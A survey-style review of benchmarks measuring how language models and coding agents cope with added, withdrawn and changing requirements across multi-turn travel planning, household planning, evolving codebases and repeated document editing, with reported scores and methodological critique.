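Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, measured residue from withdrawn requests in short Python tasks. The user asks for several extra functions with particular names and later withdraws one of these requests, and the model then writes the program. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs when there were two requests, 23.8% when there were five, and 40.3% when there were eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included it in about 600 programs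 each. The effect may be partly due to the setup, since the hardest version leaves seven nearly identical requests in force, which makes it easy to include the eighth by mistake.

A model can also state the current rules correctly and still follow an old one. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on rules that a program can check, such as writing without commas. The untrained model obeyed 79% of the current rules and still followed about 11% of the withdrawn ones. When asked to write down the rules before each answer, it obeyed 59% of the current rules and followed 16% of the withdrawn ones, because its lists were almost always wrong. GPT 5.5 benefited from a similar request in the prompt recap, so whether a written list helps may depend on how well the model writes it.

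Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep an accurate list of the rules. The model listed them correctly at 92% of turns, but it followed withdrawn rules 26% of the time, more than twice as often as before. Only a further stage of training, which contrasted replies that followed a withdrawn rule with replies that didn't, reduced this rate to 4%. The rate was still 9% on a harder test that included unfamiliar kinds of rules.

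Yang also trained models to write down which rules were in force, and rewarded them for obeying those rules and ignoring the others. Before this training, Qwen3-32B lost 32.5 points over the first 30 turns of *SEQUOR*'s Tuples conversations; afterward, it lost 3.0. Because the rules in Tuples never change, this result demonstrates better memory for old rules, although Yang attributes it to the model's ability to keep up as the rules change.

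## Planning when constraints arrive one after another

Constraints on a plan interact more than *SEQUOR*'s style rules, since an agent can usually follow one of those rules without disturbing the others. If a user asks for a better hotel, less money is left for restaurants, so the agent has to recheck the whole trip. In an early test, two models from 2024 often satisfied the newest constraint by going over a budget that their previous plan had met. But they also often did better when the constraints arrived one after another than when they received them all at once.

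### One trip in one, two or three messages

*FLEX-TRAVELPLANNER* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) adapts 120 queries from TravelPlanner, the single-round travel benchmark. It simplifies the task in one respect by listing the available flights, hotels and restaurants with their prices in the prompt, so the model only has to write the itinerary and doesn't search for anything.

A global constraint applies to the whole trip, and the only one in this test is the budget. Local constraints, such as room type, hotel rules or restaurant cuisine, each apply to one part of the trip. The model can check a local constraint by looking at one booking, but it has to add up every cost to check the budget.

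Each query has N constraints. In the one-turn version, the user gives all of them in the first message. In the two-turn version, the user holds one back for a second message, and in the three-turn version the user holds back two and adds them one at a time. By the last message, the model has the same constraints in every version.

Oh and colleagues score the plans by their constraint pass rate:

pass rate = (constraints satisfied, summed over all plans) / (constraints given, summed over all plans)

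If one plan satisfies 1 of 2 constraints and another satisfies 4 of 4, the pass rate is 5/6, or 83%. Each query has only one budget, so the global pass rate is the share of plans within budget.

### How a dog breaks a budget

Suppose two people are flying from Dallas to Peoria for two nights with a budget of $800. The flights cost $320, a hotel at $60 per person per night costs $240, and meals cost $180. The $740 total is within budget.

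The user then adds that they are bringing a dog. The hotel doesn't take pets, and the cheapest one that does costs $90 per person per night, or $360 in all. If the model changes only the hotel, the plan satisfies the room rule, but the total rises to $860 and breaks the budget, which the user didn't mention in the second message. To satisfy both, the model has to change something else. It could choose cheaper restaurants, cutting the cost of meals to $110 and the total to $790.

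The opposite order is easier. If the user mentions the dog first, the model may plan a trip for $860. When the user then sets a limit of $800, the message draws attention to the cost, and the model can switch to cheaper restaurants without affecting the rule about pets.

### Budget first or budget last

The results for the two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, fit this pattern.

| Order of constraints | GPT-4o, local | GPT-4o, budget | Llama, local | Llama, budget |
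|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Two turns, budget last | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Two turns, local constraint last | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Three turns, budget last | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Three turns, local constraint last | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

In the two-turn tests, GPT-4o's plans stayed within budget 63% of the time when the budget was given last and 47% when it was given first. For Llama, the rates were 67% and 45%. The paper's text gives 52% instead of 45%, but its table lists 52% as the three-turn result. With 120 plans, each rate has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so the two-turn differences are probably real. The three-turn differences, 8 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama, could be due to chance.

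Oh and colleagues also tracked individual plans from one turn to the next. After the user added a local constraint, more plans went from within budget to over budget than from over budget to within it.

Comparison with the all-at-once condition suggests that most of the order effect comes from improvement when the budget is given last, rather than from later constraints damaging plans that were fine before. GPT-4o's budget pass rate was 11 points higher than in the all-at-once condition when the budget came last, and 5 points lower when it came first. Llama's was 23 points higher when the budget came last and 1 point higher when it came first.

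### When giving constraints in pieces helps

In 11 of the 16 comparisons in the table, the pass rate was higher when the constraints arrived over several turns than when they arrived together. Llama improved in all eight of its comparisons. GPT-4o improved in three, all on the budget, while its pass rate on local constraints fell by 1 to 4 points. Oh and colleagues suggest introducing constraints in sequence as a strategy for complex planning.

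Laban and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but in a different kind of conversation. In their sharded conversations, the first message states only the goal, so a model that answers immediately has to guess the details. In Flex-TravelPlanner, the first message contains the travel data and all but one or two of the constraints, so the model's first plan is a usable draft. The model then gets another attempt, which might improve the plan even if the user added nothing new.

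Models may also give more weight to whatever comes last. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that, even within a single instruction, models are more likely to follow a constraint the later it appears. Adding a conflicting constraint also made models less likely to follow the earlier one. If models do favor later constraints, a user who cares most about the budget might do well to repeat it at the end.

Oh and colleagues conclude that strong single-turn performance doesn't guarantee strong multi-turn performance, because Llama overtook GPT-4o in the two-turn setting. But Llama leads by a point or less in simple averages of the two-turn rows, so it would be safer to say that GPT-4o's lead disappeared. The results come from a workshop poster and cover only two models, which are too few to establish a general pattern.

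Users in the test also only reveal constraints and never revise them, for example by raising the budget or deciding to leave the dog at home. Oh and colleagues left out revisions to make sure that every query had a solution.

### Preferences that conflict with the budget

A separate set of 134 queries tests whether models prioritize constraints correctly. After giving a budget, the user adds a preference, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant at least twice "if possible." In each query, Oh and colleagues set the budget too low to cover the preference along with everything else, so the right response is to keep to the budget and give up the preference.

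GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of these queries and Llama in 61.9%. Oh and colleagues conclude that models wrongly favor new, low-priority preferences over older, more important constraints.

That may be part of the explanation, but both models often went over budget even without a conflicting preference. In the two-turn version of the main test, where an ordinary local constraint came last, 53% of GPT-4o's plans and 55% of Llama's were over budget. The comparison is rough because the queries are different, but the conflicting preference seems to have added only about 6 or 7 percentage points. Many of the violations may have happened because the models failed to add up the costs, rather than because they didn't see that the budget mattered more.

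Some users might also accept a trip slightly over budget. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) points out that people tend to state requirements as strict cutoffs but weigh gains against losses when they judge complete options. A traveller who asked to spend at most $800 might pay $810 for a plan with better restaurants. Flex-TravelPlanner counts that plan as a violation, just like one that costs $1,500. *Trip+* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, avoids some of this ambiguity by instructing the agent in its prompt to satisfy hard constraints first and to treat earlier constraints as still in force unless the user cancels, replaces or relaxes them.

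### Later results on the same design

*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the multi-turn test with agents that had to search for flights, hotels and restaurants themselves, and added the number of travellers as a second global constraint. Its main score is the share of plans that meet every requirement, including common-sense rules such as visiting cities in a sensible order.

The order of the constraints made little difference to this score. In three turns, a standard single agent passed 15.3% of the time when the global constraint came last and 17.2% when the local one did. Choi and colleagues' system, which uses separate agents to list the constraints, write the plan and check it, passed 33.6% and 31.8% of the time, respectively. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) likewise reports 37.5% and 37.3% for a system built on a small trained model. These results don't rule out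 an effect of order on whether plans stay within budget, because a plan can fail the stricter score for many other reasons.

The number of turns seems to have mattered more. Choi and colleagues' single agent, which had to do its own searching, passed 26–30% of the time in two turns but only 15–17% in three.

An agent can also exceed its budget without any new message from the user. Bui and colleagues had an agent plan five-day trips one day at a time, and the share of plans that satisfied the budget fell from 98% on the first day to 42% on the fifth. They argue that the growing record of searches dilutes the model's attention to the budget. But if each day's figure is based on total spending so far, some decline is inevitable, because that total grows each day.

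### Constraints that appear when a plan breaks them

Flex-TravelPlanner reveals constraints on a scripted schedule, while *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reveals them in response to the model's plans. AdaPlanBench has 307 household tasks, such as opening a tight jar of pickles or smoothing a wrinkled suit. Each task has a list of hidden constraints, and the model learns of one only after proposing a plan that violates it.

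There are two kinds of constraints. A world constraint is a missing or broken tool, such as having no iron in the house. A user constraint is a preference about how to do the task, such as not wanting to use anything that generates high heat.

Liu and colleagues created these constraints by blocking the most likely solutions. Three language models proposed plans for each task. A model then extracted the tools from those plans and either made them unavailable or invented preferences that ruled them out. The three planners tried again under the new constraints, and the process repeated for three rounds. A checking model removed constraints that contradicted each other or ruled out a known solution, to keep the tasks solvable. The main test uses the constraints collected after two rounds, which average about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints per task.

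The easiest version of the pickle jar task has ten constraints. The house has no butter knife, large bowl or rubber mallet, and the user has seven preferences, one of which is not to hold a glass jar under a running tap. Suppose the model suggests warming the lid under the tap and then hitting it with a mallet. The conversation could go as follows:

1. A judge, GPT-5.4, compares the plan with all ten constraints and finds two violations, the missing mallet and the running tap.
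2. A simulated user tells the model that there is no mallet. When a plan violates both kinds of constraint, the user mentions only the world constraints, so the model doesn't yet hear about the tap.
3. The model drops the mallet but keeps the hot water. The user now objects to holding the jar under the tap.
4. The model suggests gripping the lid with a dry dish towel. This violates none of the ten constraints, so the conversation ends.

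The model has succeeded in finding a valid plan without ever learning about the other eight constraints.

A conversation also ends, and counts as a failure, if the model produces no valid plan and violates no new constraint for two turns in a row. By then it is repeating mistakes the user has already pointed out. Conversations are limited to 20 turns, but only one, with GPT-5, reached the limit. Most models averaged between 4.5 and 6.5 turns.

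A valid plan may still be useless, so three other models rate it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. To count as correct, the final plan must satisfy all the constraints and average at least 4 on every quality. Nobody carries out the plans, so the score depends on how reliable the judge models are.

### Valid plans that don't work

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model ended with a valid plan and the percentage on which that plan was also good enough to count as correct.

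| Model | Valid plan | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.2 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 67.8 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 14.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the second column are ±4 to 6 points. Stronger models than GPT-5 have come out since, so its 67.8% is weak evidence of the best score possible today.

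The ten models failed 63.6% of tasks on average, much more often because their plans were poor than because they ignored constraints. In 17.9% of tasks they never found a valid plan, usually because they kept violating constraints they already knew about. In another 45.7%, they satisfied every constraint, but the judges rated their plan too low to pass.

Some of these plans are absurd. Gemini-3.1-Pro's plan for smoothing a wrinkled shirt was to lay it on the floor under a mattress for an hour. GPT-5's plan for repairing a lamp with damaged wiring was to cover the plug with a plastic bag, write a warning on it and put the lamp away in a box. This plan is safe and breaks no constraint, but it does not repair the lamp.

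The scores depend heavily on the required rating, but the ranking of the models changes much less. If an average of 3 were enough, Gemini-3.1-Pro would score 68.7% instead of 34.5%, and GPT-5 would score 84.7%.

Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of help, one of which was adding a list of all the constraints revealed so far to every prompt. The list typically raised the share of valid plans by 5 to 15 points, but for three of the four models tested, the share of correct plans rose by less than 3 points. On database questions, where the main difficulty was working out what the user wanted, a similar reminder recovered most of GPT 5.5's losses after task switches. Household tasks also require the model to invent a method that works when the obvious ones are unavailable.

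In the other experiment, the simulated user told the model which qualities of a valid plan the judges had found too weak, and the model revised its plan. The share of correct plans rose by about 10 points, but the share of valid plans fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones, because the revisions broke constraints that the earlier plan had satisfied. As with the dog and the budget, the model fixed what the user had just mentioned and damaged something else. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models may give too much weight to recent feedback.

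Liu and colleagues found that user constraints were harder than world constraints when they tested each kind alone, and that the two together were hardest. They suggest this is because one preference can rule out many tools. For example, a user's dislike of striking glass eliminates every way to open the jar that involves hitting it, whereas a missing mallet eliminates only one.

Plans got worse as conversations went on and constraints accumulated. Selection could explain part of this decline. A conversation ends as soon as the model finds a valid plan, so the tasks still running at turn six are likely to be the difficult ones.

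### Fixed schedules and triggered constraints

When constraints follow a fixed schedule, every model receives the same information at the same time, which makes scores easy to compare. But a new constraint doesn't always require a new plan. For example, if the user adds that the hotel must accept dogs and the planned hotel already does, the model can pass without changing the itinerary.

In AdaPlanBench, each new constraint rules out the plan the model has just proposed, so the model always has to change something. This is also closer to how people often discover constraints, since few would think to mention that they have no mallet until someone suggested using one. The number of constraints is less realistic than their timing, because people rarely have 22 unspoken preferences about a household chore.

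The disadvantage is that the test differs from model to model. One model may find a valid plan immediately and never have to revise it, while another uncovers a dozen constraints on the same task. The main results also don't include a condition where models receive all the constraints at once, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from learning them gradually. A model given all 42 constraints at the start might do better, or it might fail to keep track of them all.

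AdaPlanBench, like Flex-TravelPlanner, never withdraws a constraint. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes withdrawals in travel-planning conversations of up to 15 user turns. In one set of tasks, the user makes impossible requests and later takes them back. In another, the user switches between two similar itineraries and may ask the agent to merge them. A third set reveals some preferences only when the agent makes a mistake or asks a question, much as AdaPlanBench does.

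No model succeeded on more than half of the easy tasks, and scores on the hard sets fell below 10%. Even under a looser rule that allows up to three minor violations, the best model, GPT-5.2, reached 45% overall. The hard tasks can also require more than 150 tool calls, so withdrawn requests are only one possible reason for the low scores.

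## Codebases that must keep working as requirements change

A coding agent can rarely start from scratch when requirements change, because the files, data formats and commands it has already created depend on one another. A travel-planning agent, by contrast, can simply write a new itinerary when a traveller adds a dog to the trip. EvoCode-Bench, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, tests how well agents build on their earlier decisions by having them keep editing their own files. The best agent earned 54% of the available credit when it built on its own work, and solved 77% of the same rounds when it started each one from a reference state.

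### A build tool whose rules change

EvoCode-Bench has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one task in which the agent writes buildctl, a command-line tool that builds software from several parts. The round-1 specification requires unrelated parts to keep building when one part fails. A script then tests the finished tool with 24 test cases. In round 2, the user asks for configuration files that can import one another and contain variables, and the new script checks these features along with everything from round 1.

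Round 5 reverses the rule about failures. The user now wants the tool to start nothing new after a failure and to report the unstarted parts as "cancelled". The old behaviour should apply only with the `--keep-going` option. The agent has to rework the build-scheduling code without breaking imports, variables or anything else from the first four rounds. The test script replaces its checks of the old failure rule and keeps the others.

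Every task includes at least one correction and one conflict, and 110 of the 227 rounds contain one or the other. The agent keeps the same container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and the same conversation from round to round. Engineers wrote a reference solution for every round, and reviewers checked whether a program with a different design could pass the tests.

### Two scores, MT@4 and SR

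MT@4, the multi-turn score, gives an agent four independent attempts at each task. Let r be 1 if attempt a at task t passes round i, and 0 if it doesn't. Fail-stop scoring also sets r to 0 for every round after the first failure. With T tasks and Nₜ rounds in task t,

MT@4 = (1/T) × Σₜ [ (1/Nₜ) × Σᵢ max(rₜ₁ᵢ, rₜ₂ᵢ, rₜ₃ᵢ, rₜ₄ᵢ) ].

Suppose a task has five rounds, and the four attempts pass the first 2, 1, 4 and 0 of them. At least one attempt passed each of rounds 1 to 4, so the task's MT@4 score is 4/5, or 0.8. The attempts passed 1.75 rounds on average, or 0.35 of the task. Under fail-stop scoring, MT@4 always equals the score of the attempt that passed the most rounds. Like pass@k, it suits a user who can discard failed attempts.

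SR, the single-round score, removes the agent's own history. The test software applies the reference solutions for all earlier rounds, then gives the agent one attempt at the next instruction. If s is 1 for a solved round and 0 otherwise,

SR = (1/227) × Σ s, summed over all rounds of all tasks.

### Results for 13 agents

All models ran in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives them a command line inside the container. "Completed" is the percentage of tasks in which at least one attempt passed the final round.

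| Model | MT@4 | SR | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 38.5 |
| Opus-4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 31.9 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6 | 56.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 29.4 | 57.3 | 15.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 11.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.4 | 46.3 | 0.0 |
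| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.7 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Doubao-2.0 | 1.9 | 23.8 | 0.0 |

The top three agents completed eleven, ten and nine tasks, so their order is uncertain. Shen and colleagues emphasize that Opus-4.6 had the highest SR but only the third-highest MT@4. Its lead over Opus-4.7 on SR is five rounds out of 227, which could easily be chance. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

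Weak agents fell much further behind on MT@4 than on SR. When starting from a reference state, Qwen3.5-397B solved more than half as many rounds as Opus-4.7, but its multi-turn score was less than a tenth of Opus-4.7's. Some of this widening gap is inevitable because the chances of failure compound over rounds.

For twelve of the agents, SR exceeded MT@4 by 22 to 40 points. The exception is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, whose SR was lower than its MT@4. Shen and colleagues note that 60% of its multi-turn failures came in round 1. That would explain a low MT@4, but not why the agent did even worse when it started from a correct workspace. Models with similar MT@4 scores solved about 46% of rounds under that condition. A technical fault may have affected MiMo's SR runs. It was the only model that the researchers accessed through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers.

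### Pass rates by round

In round 1, at least one of the four attempts passed for 46.7% of agent-task pairs. The rate fell to 36.4% in round 2, 26.9% in round 3, 22.8% in round 4 and 21.3% in round 5. It was 15.8% in round 8 and 7.7% in round 10, but only five tasks last that long.

This rate cannot rise within a task, because an attempt ends when it fails. SR stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so the later instructions don't seem much harder in themselves. Part of the growing gap between the two scores comes from the scoring rule, which gives zero for rounds that an agent never attempted.

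The steepest losses come early. Of the combinations that passed round 1, 78% also passed round 2, and of those that passed round 4, 93% passed round 5. The combinations left by round 5 presumably involve stronger agents or easier tasks, so round 5 isn't necessarily easier than round 2.

Success also became less repeatable. All four attempts passed round 1 in 31.4% of combinations, but all four passed round 3 in only 7.7%. At least one attempt passed round 3 in 26.9% of combinations.

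### Extensions, corrections and conflicts

In the first three rounds, agents passed 43.2% of extensions, 31.9% of corrections and 25.0% of conflicts. Shen and colleagues conclude that revising a requirement is harder than adding one. All three rates were about 24% in rounds 4 to 6, and they differed by only 2 or 3 points after that.

The early difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Round 1 has only extensions, because there is nothing yet to correct or contradict, and its pass rate is the highest, which raises the average for extensions. Rounds 2 and 3 averaged 31.7% across all kinds of change, almost the same as the rate for corrections. Conflicts still look somewhat harder, but a comparison that excluded round 1 would be more convincing.

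### Missed requirements and broken features

A language model labelled the cause of each failed round, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Missed requirements, meaning the program lacked something the current specification asked for, accounted for 87–90% of failures in each group of agents (the top three, the next four and the bottom six). An agent reaches a round only after passing all the earlier tests, so in most cases it presumably failed to deliver the newest request.

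Regressions were rarer, at 2.4% of failures in extension rounds and 11.2% in correction rounds. In conflict rounds, 14.9% of failures came from old behaviour that the agent left in the program after the user had asked for something different. For example, buildctl might keep building unrelated parts after a failure even without `--keep-going`.

Among the bottom six agents, 57.4% of failed attempts ended in the first fifth of the task, compared with 29.4% for the middle group and 14.4% for the top three. Shen and colleagues infer that weak agents need better basic coding, middling ones need to keep track of changed specifications, and strong ones need to avoid regressions. The last two inferences rest on few failures. Regressions accounted for six of the top group's 17 failures in round 2 (35%), and leftover behaviour for five of the middle group's 22 in round 5 (23%). Weak agents may have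 the same problems but fail too early for them to appear.

### Requirements kept in a project file

In four of the tasks, the requirements are in a project file, such as *AGENTS.md*. The user's message may say only that the file has changed, so the agent has to read the file to find out how. Agents averaged 50.1 MT@4 on these document-driven tasks, compared with 20.9 on tasks where the user sends short follow-up messages and 20.7 on tasks where each message contains a detailed specification. Opus-4.6 completed all four document-driven tasks.

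A file that always states the current rules could plausibly help, much as the oracle recap helped GPT 5.5 after task switches. But these tasks may also be easier for other reasons, and Shen and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion from four of them. Giving the same task in both forms would show whether the file itself helps.

### The case for stopping at the first failure

Shen and colleagues considered letting agents continue after a failed round but rejected this because later results would be hard to interpret. If buildctl no longer compiled after round 4, a failure in round 5 might mean that the agent couldn't repair its program, or that it couldn't implement the new failure rule. They could also have replaced the broken workspace with the reference solution, but the agent would then be building on work it hadn't done, so they reserved that method for SR. Fail-stop scoring is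 easy to interpret because it identifies the first round in which the agent's program no longer meets the current requirements.

As a result, EvoCode-Bench can't measure whether an agent would repair its mistake after seeing an error message, or avoid it by asking a question first. The score also doesn't reflect how bad a failure is. An agent that fails one check in round 2 of 15 gets the same 1/15 as an agent whose program no longer starts in that round. Few users would abandon a project at the first bug, so MT@4 is a better measure of how long an agent can work unsupervised than of how much it could build with a user's help.

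### Up to 100 changes, with or without feedback

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a second attempt. The agent first builds a web server that stores two or three kinds of record, such as users and orders. The agent then receives up to 100 requests, each combining about five changes, such as adding a field or allowing users to submit an order only if the cart isn't empty.

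A program keeps a formal description of the correct server, updates it with every change and generates the tests from it, so nobody has to write a hundred rounds by hand and no language model judges the results. As in EvoCode-Bench, the tests cover the whole current specification and do not depend on how the agent organizes its code. The score is the number of rounds passed before the first unrepaired failure, with a maximum of 101 including the initial build.

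Sobal and colleagues tested seven open-weight models in six scaffolds, with 20 sequences of changes for each combination. They left out closed models because one run of the full test with GPT-5.5 would have cost about $22,700. Without retries, GLM-5 in Mini-SWE-Agent did best, averaging 6.2 rounds. No other model averaged more than 3.8 in any scaffold.

Two retries per round changed the results greatly if the agent also learned which checks had failed and how. A detailed message might report that a request returned code 404 instead of the expected 201, while a minimal one reports only that something is wrong. The table shows GLM-5's results in the OpenCode scaffold. The last column gives the per-round chance of passing that would produce the same average if every round were equally difficult.

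| Condition | Rounds passed | Implied chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 4.5 | 82% |
| Two retries, minimal feedback | 10.7 | 91% |
| Two retries, detailed feedback | 57.0 | 99% |

On this rough calculation, retries with minimal feedback rescued about half of the rounds that GLM-5 would otherwise have failed, and retries with detailed feedback rescued more than nine in ten. GLM-5 could evidently fix most of its mistakes once it knew what they were. Over many rounds, a rise from 82% to 99% makes the agent last almost 13 times as long.

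Few users could write such precise reports by hand. A developer with a thorough test suite could let the agent run it, but in StaminaBench the same suite is used for grading, so the agent learns exactly what it will be graded on. An ordinary, incomplete suite would probably help less.

In many failures, agents got the rules for valid data slightly wrong. For example, they accepted an empty value in a required field, even though the rule was in a file in their working directory. Other failures had little to do with coding. OpenHands raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and this error ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs when ten retries were allowed. Some agents shut down their own process while trying to stop the server. The scaffold also had a large effect. With two retries, GLM-5 passed 57.0 rounds in OpenCode but 15.1 in Mini-SWE-Agent, which had been its best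 scaffold without retries.

### Code that passes but gets harder to change

An agent can pass every test with a program that will be hard to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracks the quality of the code as well as its behaviour. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight rounds, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The second round adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that has written Python-specific code throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it, while one that has kept the language rules separate can just add rules for the new languages. The specifications never say how to organize the code, whereas the Conduit tasks in *Constraint decay* often do.

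Each round starts a new session in which the agent sees the code from earlier rounds and the new specification, but none of the earlier conversation. A failed test doesn't end the task, so Orlanski and colleagues can report three pass rates. A round passes strictly if the program passes every test from this and earlier rounds, in isolation if it passes all the tests for the new round, and at the core level if it passes the tests of behaviour stated or shown in the new specification.

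They measure quality in two ways. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the separate paths through a function and grows with every branch, such as an "if". Each function f has a mass that also depends on its length:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

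Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a CC of 20 and ten 25-line functions with a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 0.5. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
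|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 26.0 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7 | 23.5 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 18.9 | 51.0 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

None of the 15 models passed every round of any problem. The strict pass rates are low partly because hidden tests check details the agent must infer from the specification. GPT 5.5 passed the core tests in two thirds of rounds. Nearly half of the rounds it passed in isolation failed the strict standard because of an earlier requirement.

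Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of creating one shared function.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, about half the agents' averages of 0.68 and 0.44. They also report that erosion grew five times as fast per round in the agents' code as it did per sampled commit (a saved set of changes) in the human projects. This second comparison is less fair, because a round adds a substantial feature to a young program, while a commit may change a few lines of a mature one. The patterns used to measure verbosity also favour humans somewhat, because they are based on wasteful code that people had seen agents write.

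Cleaner code did not pass more tests. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.4's rate dropped by 1.5 points under the same prompt, and GPT 5.3 Codex's stayed the same. Untidy code doesn't appear to be the main reason that agents fail over three to eight rounds. Orlanski and colleagues argue, though, that early shortcuts compound, which is plausible for software that people maintain for years.

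### A whole release from one specification

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) is a single-round evaluation, although its name suggests a changing series of requests. It gives the agent an open-source Python project at one version and the notes for the next release, usually with the text of the linked issues. The agent has to implement the entire release, and the tests run once at the end. On average, each of the 48 tasks requires changes to 21 files and has 874 tests.

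The main score is the share of tasks in which every test passes. A second score, Fix Rate, gives partial credit as long as nothing has broken:

Fix Rate = (failing tests that now pass) / (failing tests that should pass), or 0 if any previously working test fails.

An agent that repairs 60 of 80 failing tests scores 0.75, but a single regression reduces this to 0.

GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 22.9% of SWE-EVO. Task size alone could explain this difference, which Le and colleagues interpret as a gap in the ability to evolve software over a long task. An agent with a 72.8% chance of solving each of five unrelated issues would solve all five about 20% of the time. The tasks that no agent solved combined an average of 14.8 pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit together), compared with 1.7 for the easiest tasks.

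The abstract gives the best result as 25%, by GPT-5.4, but two models scored higher in the detailed results. GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% of tasks and GLM-5 solved 37.5% in the SWE-agent scaffold, compared with 4.2% and 8.3% in OpenHands. No other model's scores differed by more than about 8 points between the two scaffolds. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the models being sensitive to the scaffold, but GLM-4.7 solved 19 tasks in one and only two in the other, a gap large enough to suggest a technical problem in one of the setups.

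They chose not to split each release into a series of requests, because splitting would guide the agent and make the test more like repeated bug fixing. They suggest such a version for future work. It would be useful because the final code and tests would be the same in both versions, so any difference in scores would come from how the agent received the requirements.

### Documents outside programming

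Most documents, unlike software, have no tests that reveal damage. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated editing by a language model. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation.

The method uses edits that can be undone. In one task, the model splits an organization's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. In the next session, it merges the files back into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers don't need to write a correct answer for each edit. They chain ten of these round trips and calculate

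RS@k = similarity between the original document and the document after k edits.

Each field has its own similarity measure. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but reordering the ingredients doesn't. A model could score well by ignoring both instructions, so Laban and colleagues checked that models attempted the edits.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
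|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Results after two edits can be misleading. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 had the same score at that point but were 16 points apart by the end.

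The damage slows over successive round trips, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 ended at 71.5%, but it would have ended at 56% if it had lost 5.7% of the remaining content in every round trip. One possible reason is that most documents have fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones. In a longer test with 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score kept falling and ended at 58.7%.

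Most of the loss came in sudden drops. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for 80.9% of GPT 5.4's total loss, and 55.2% of its runs had at least one such drop. A user may therefore see several clean edits and reasonably start to trust the model just before it badly damages part of the file.

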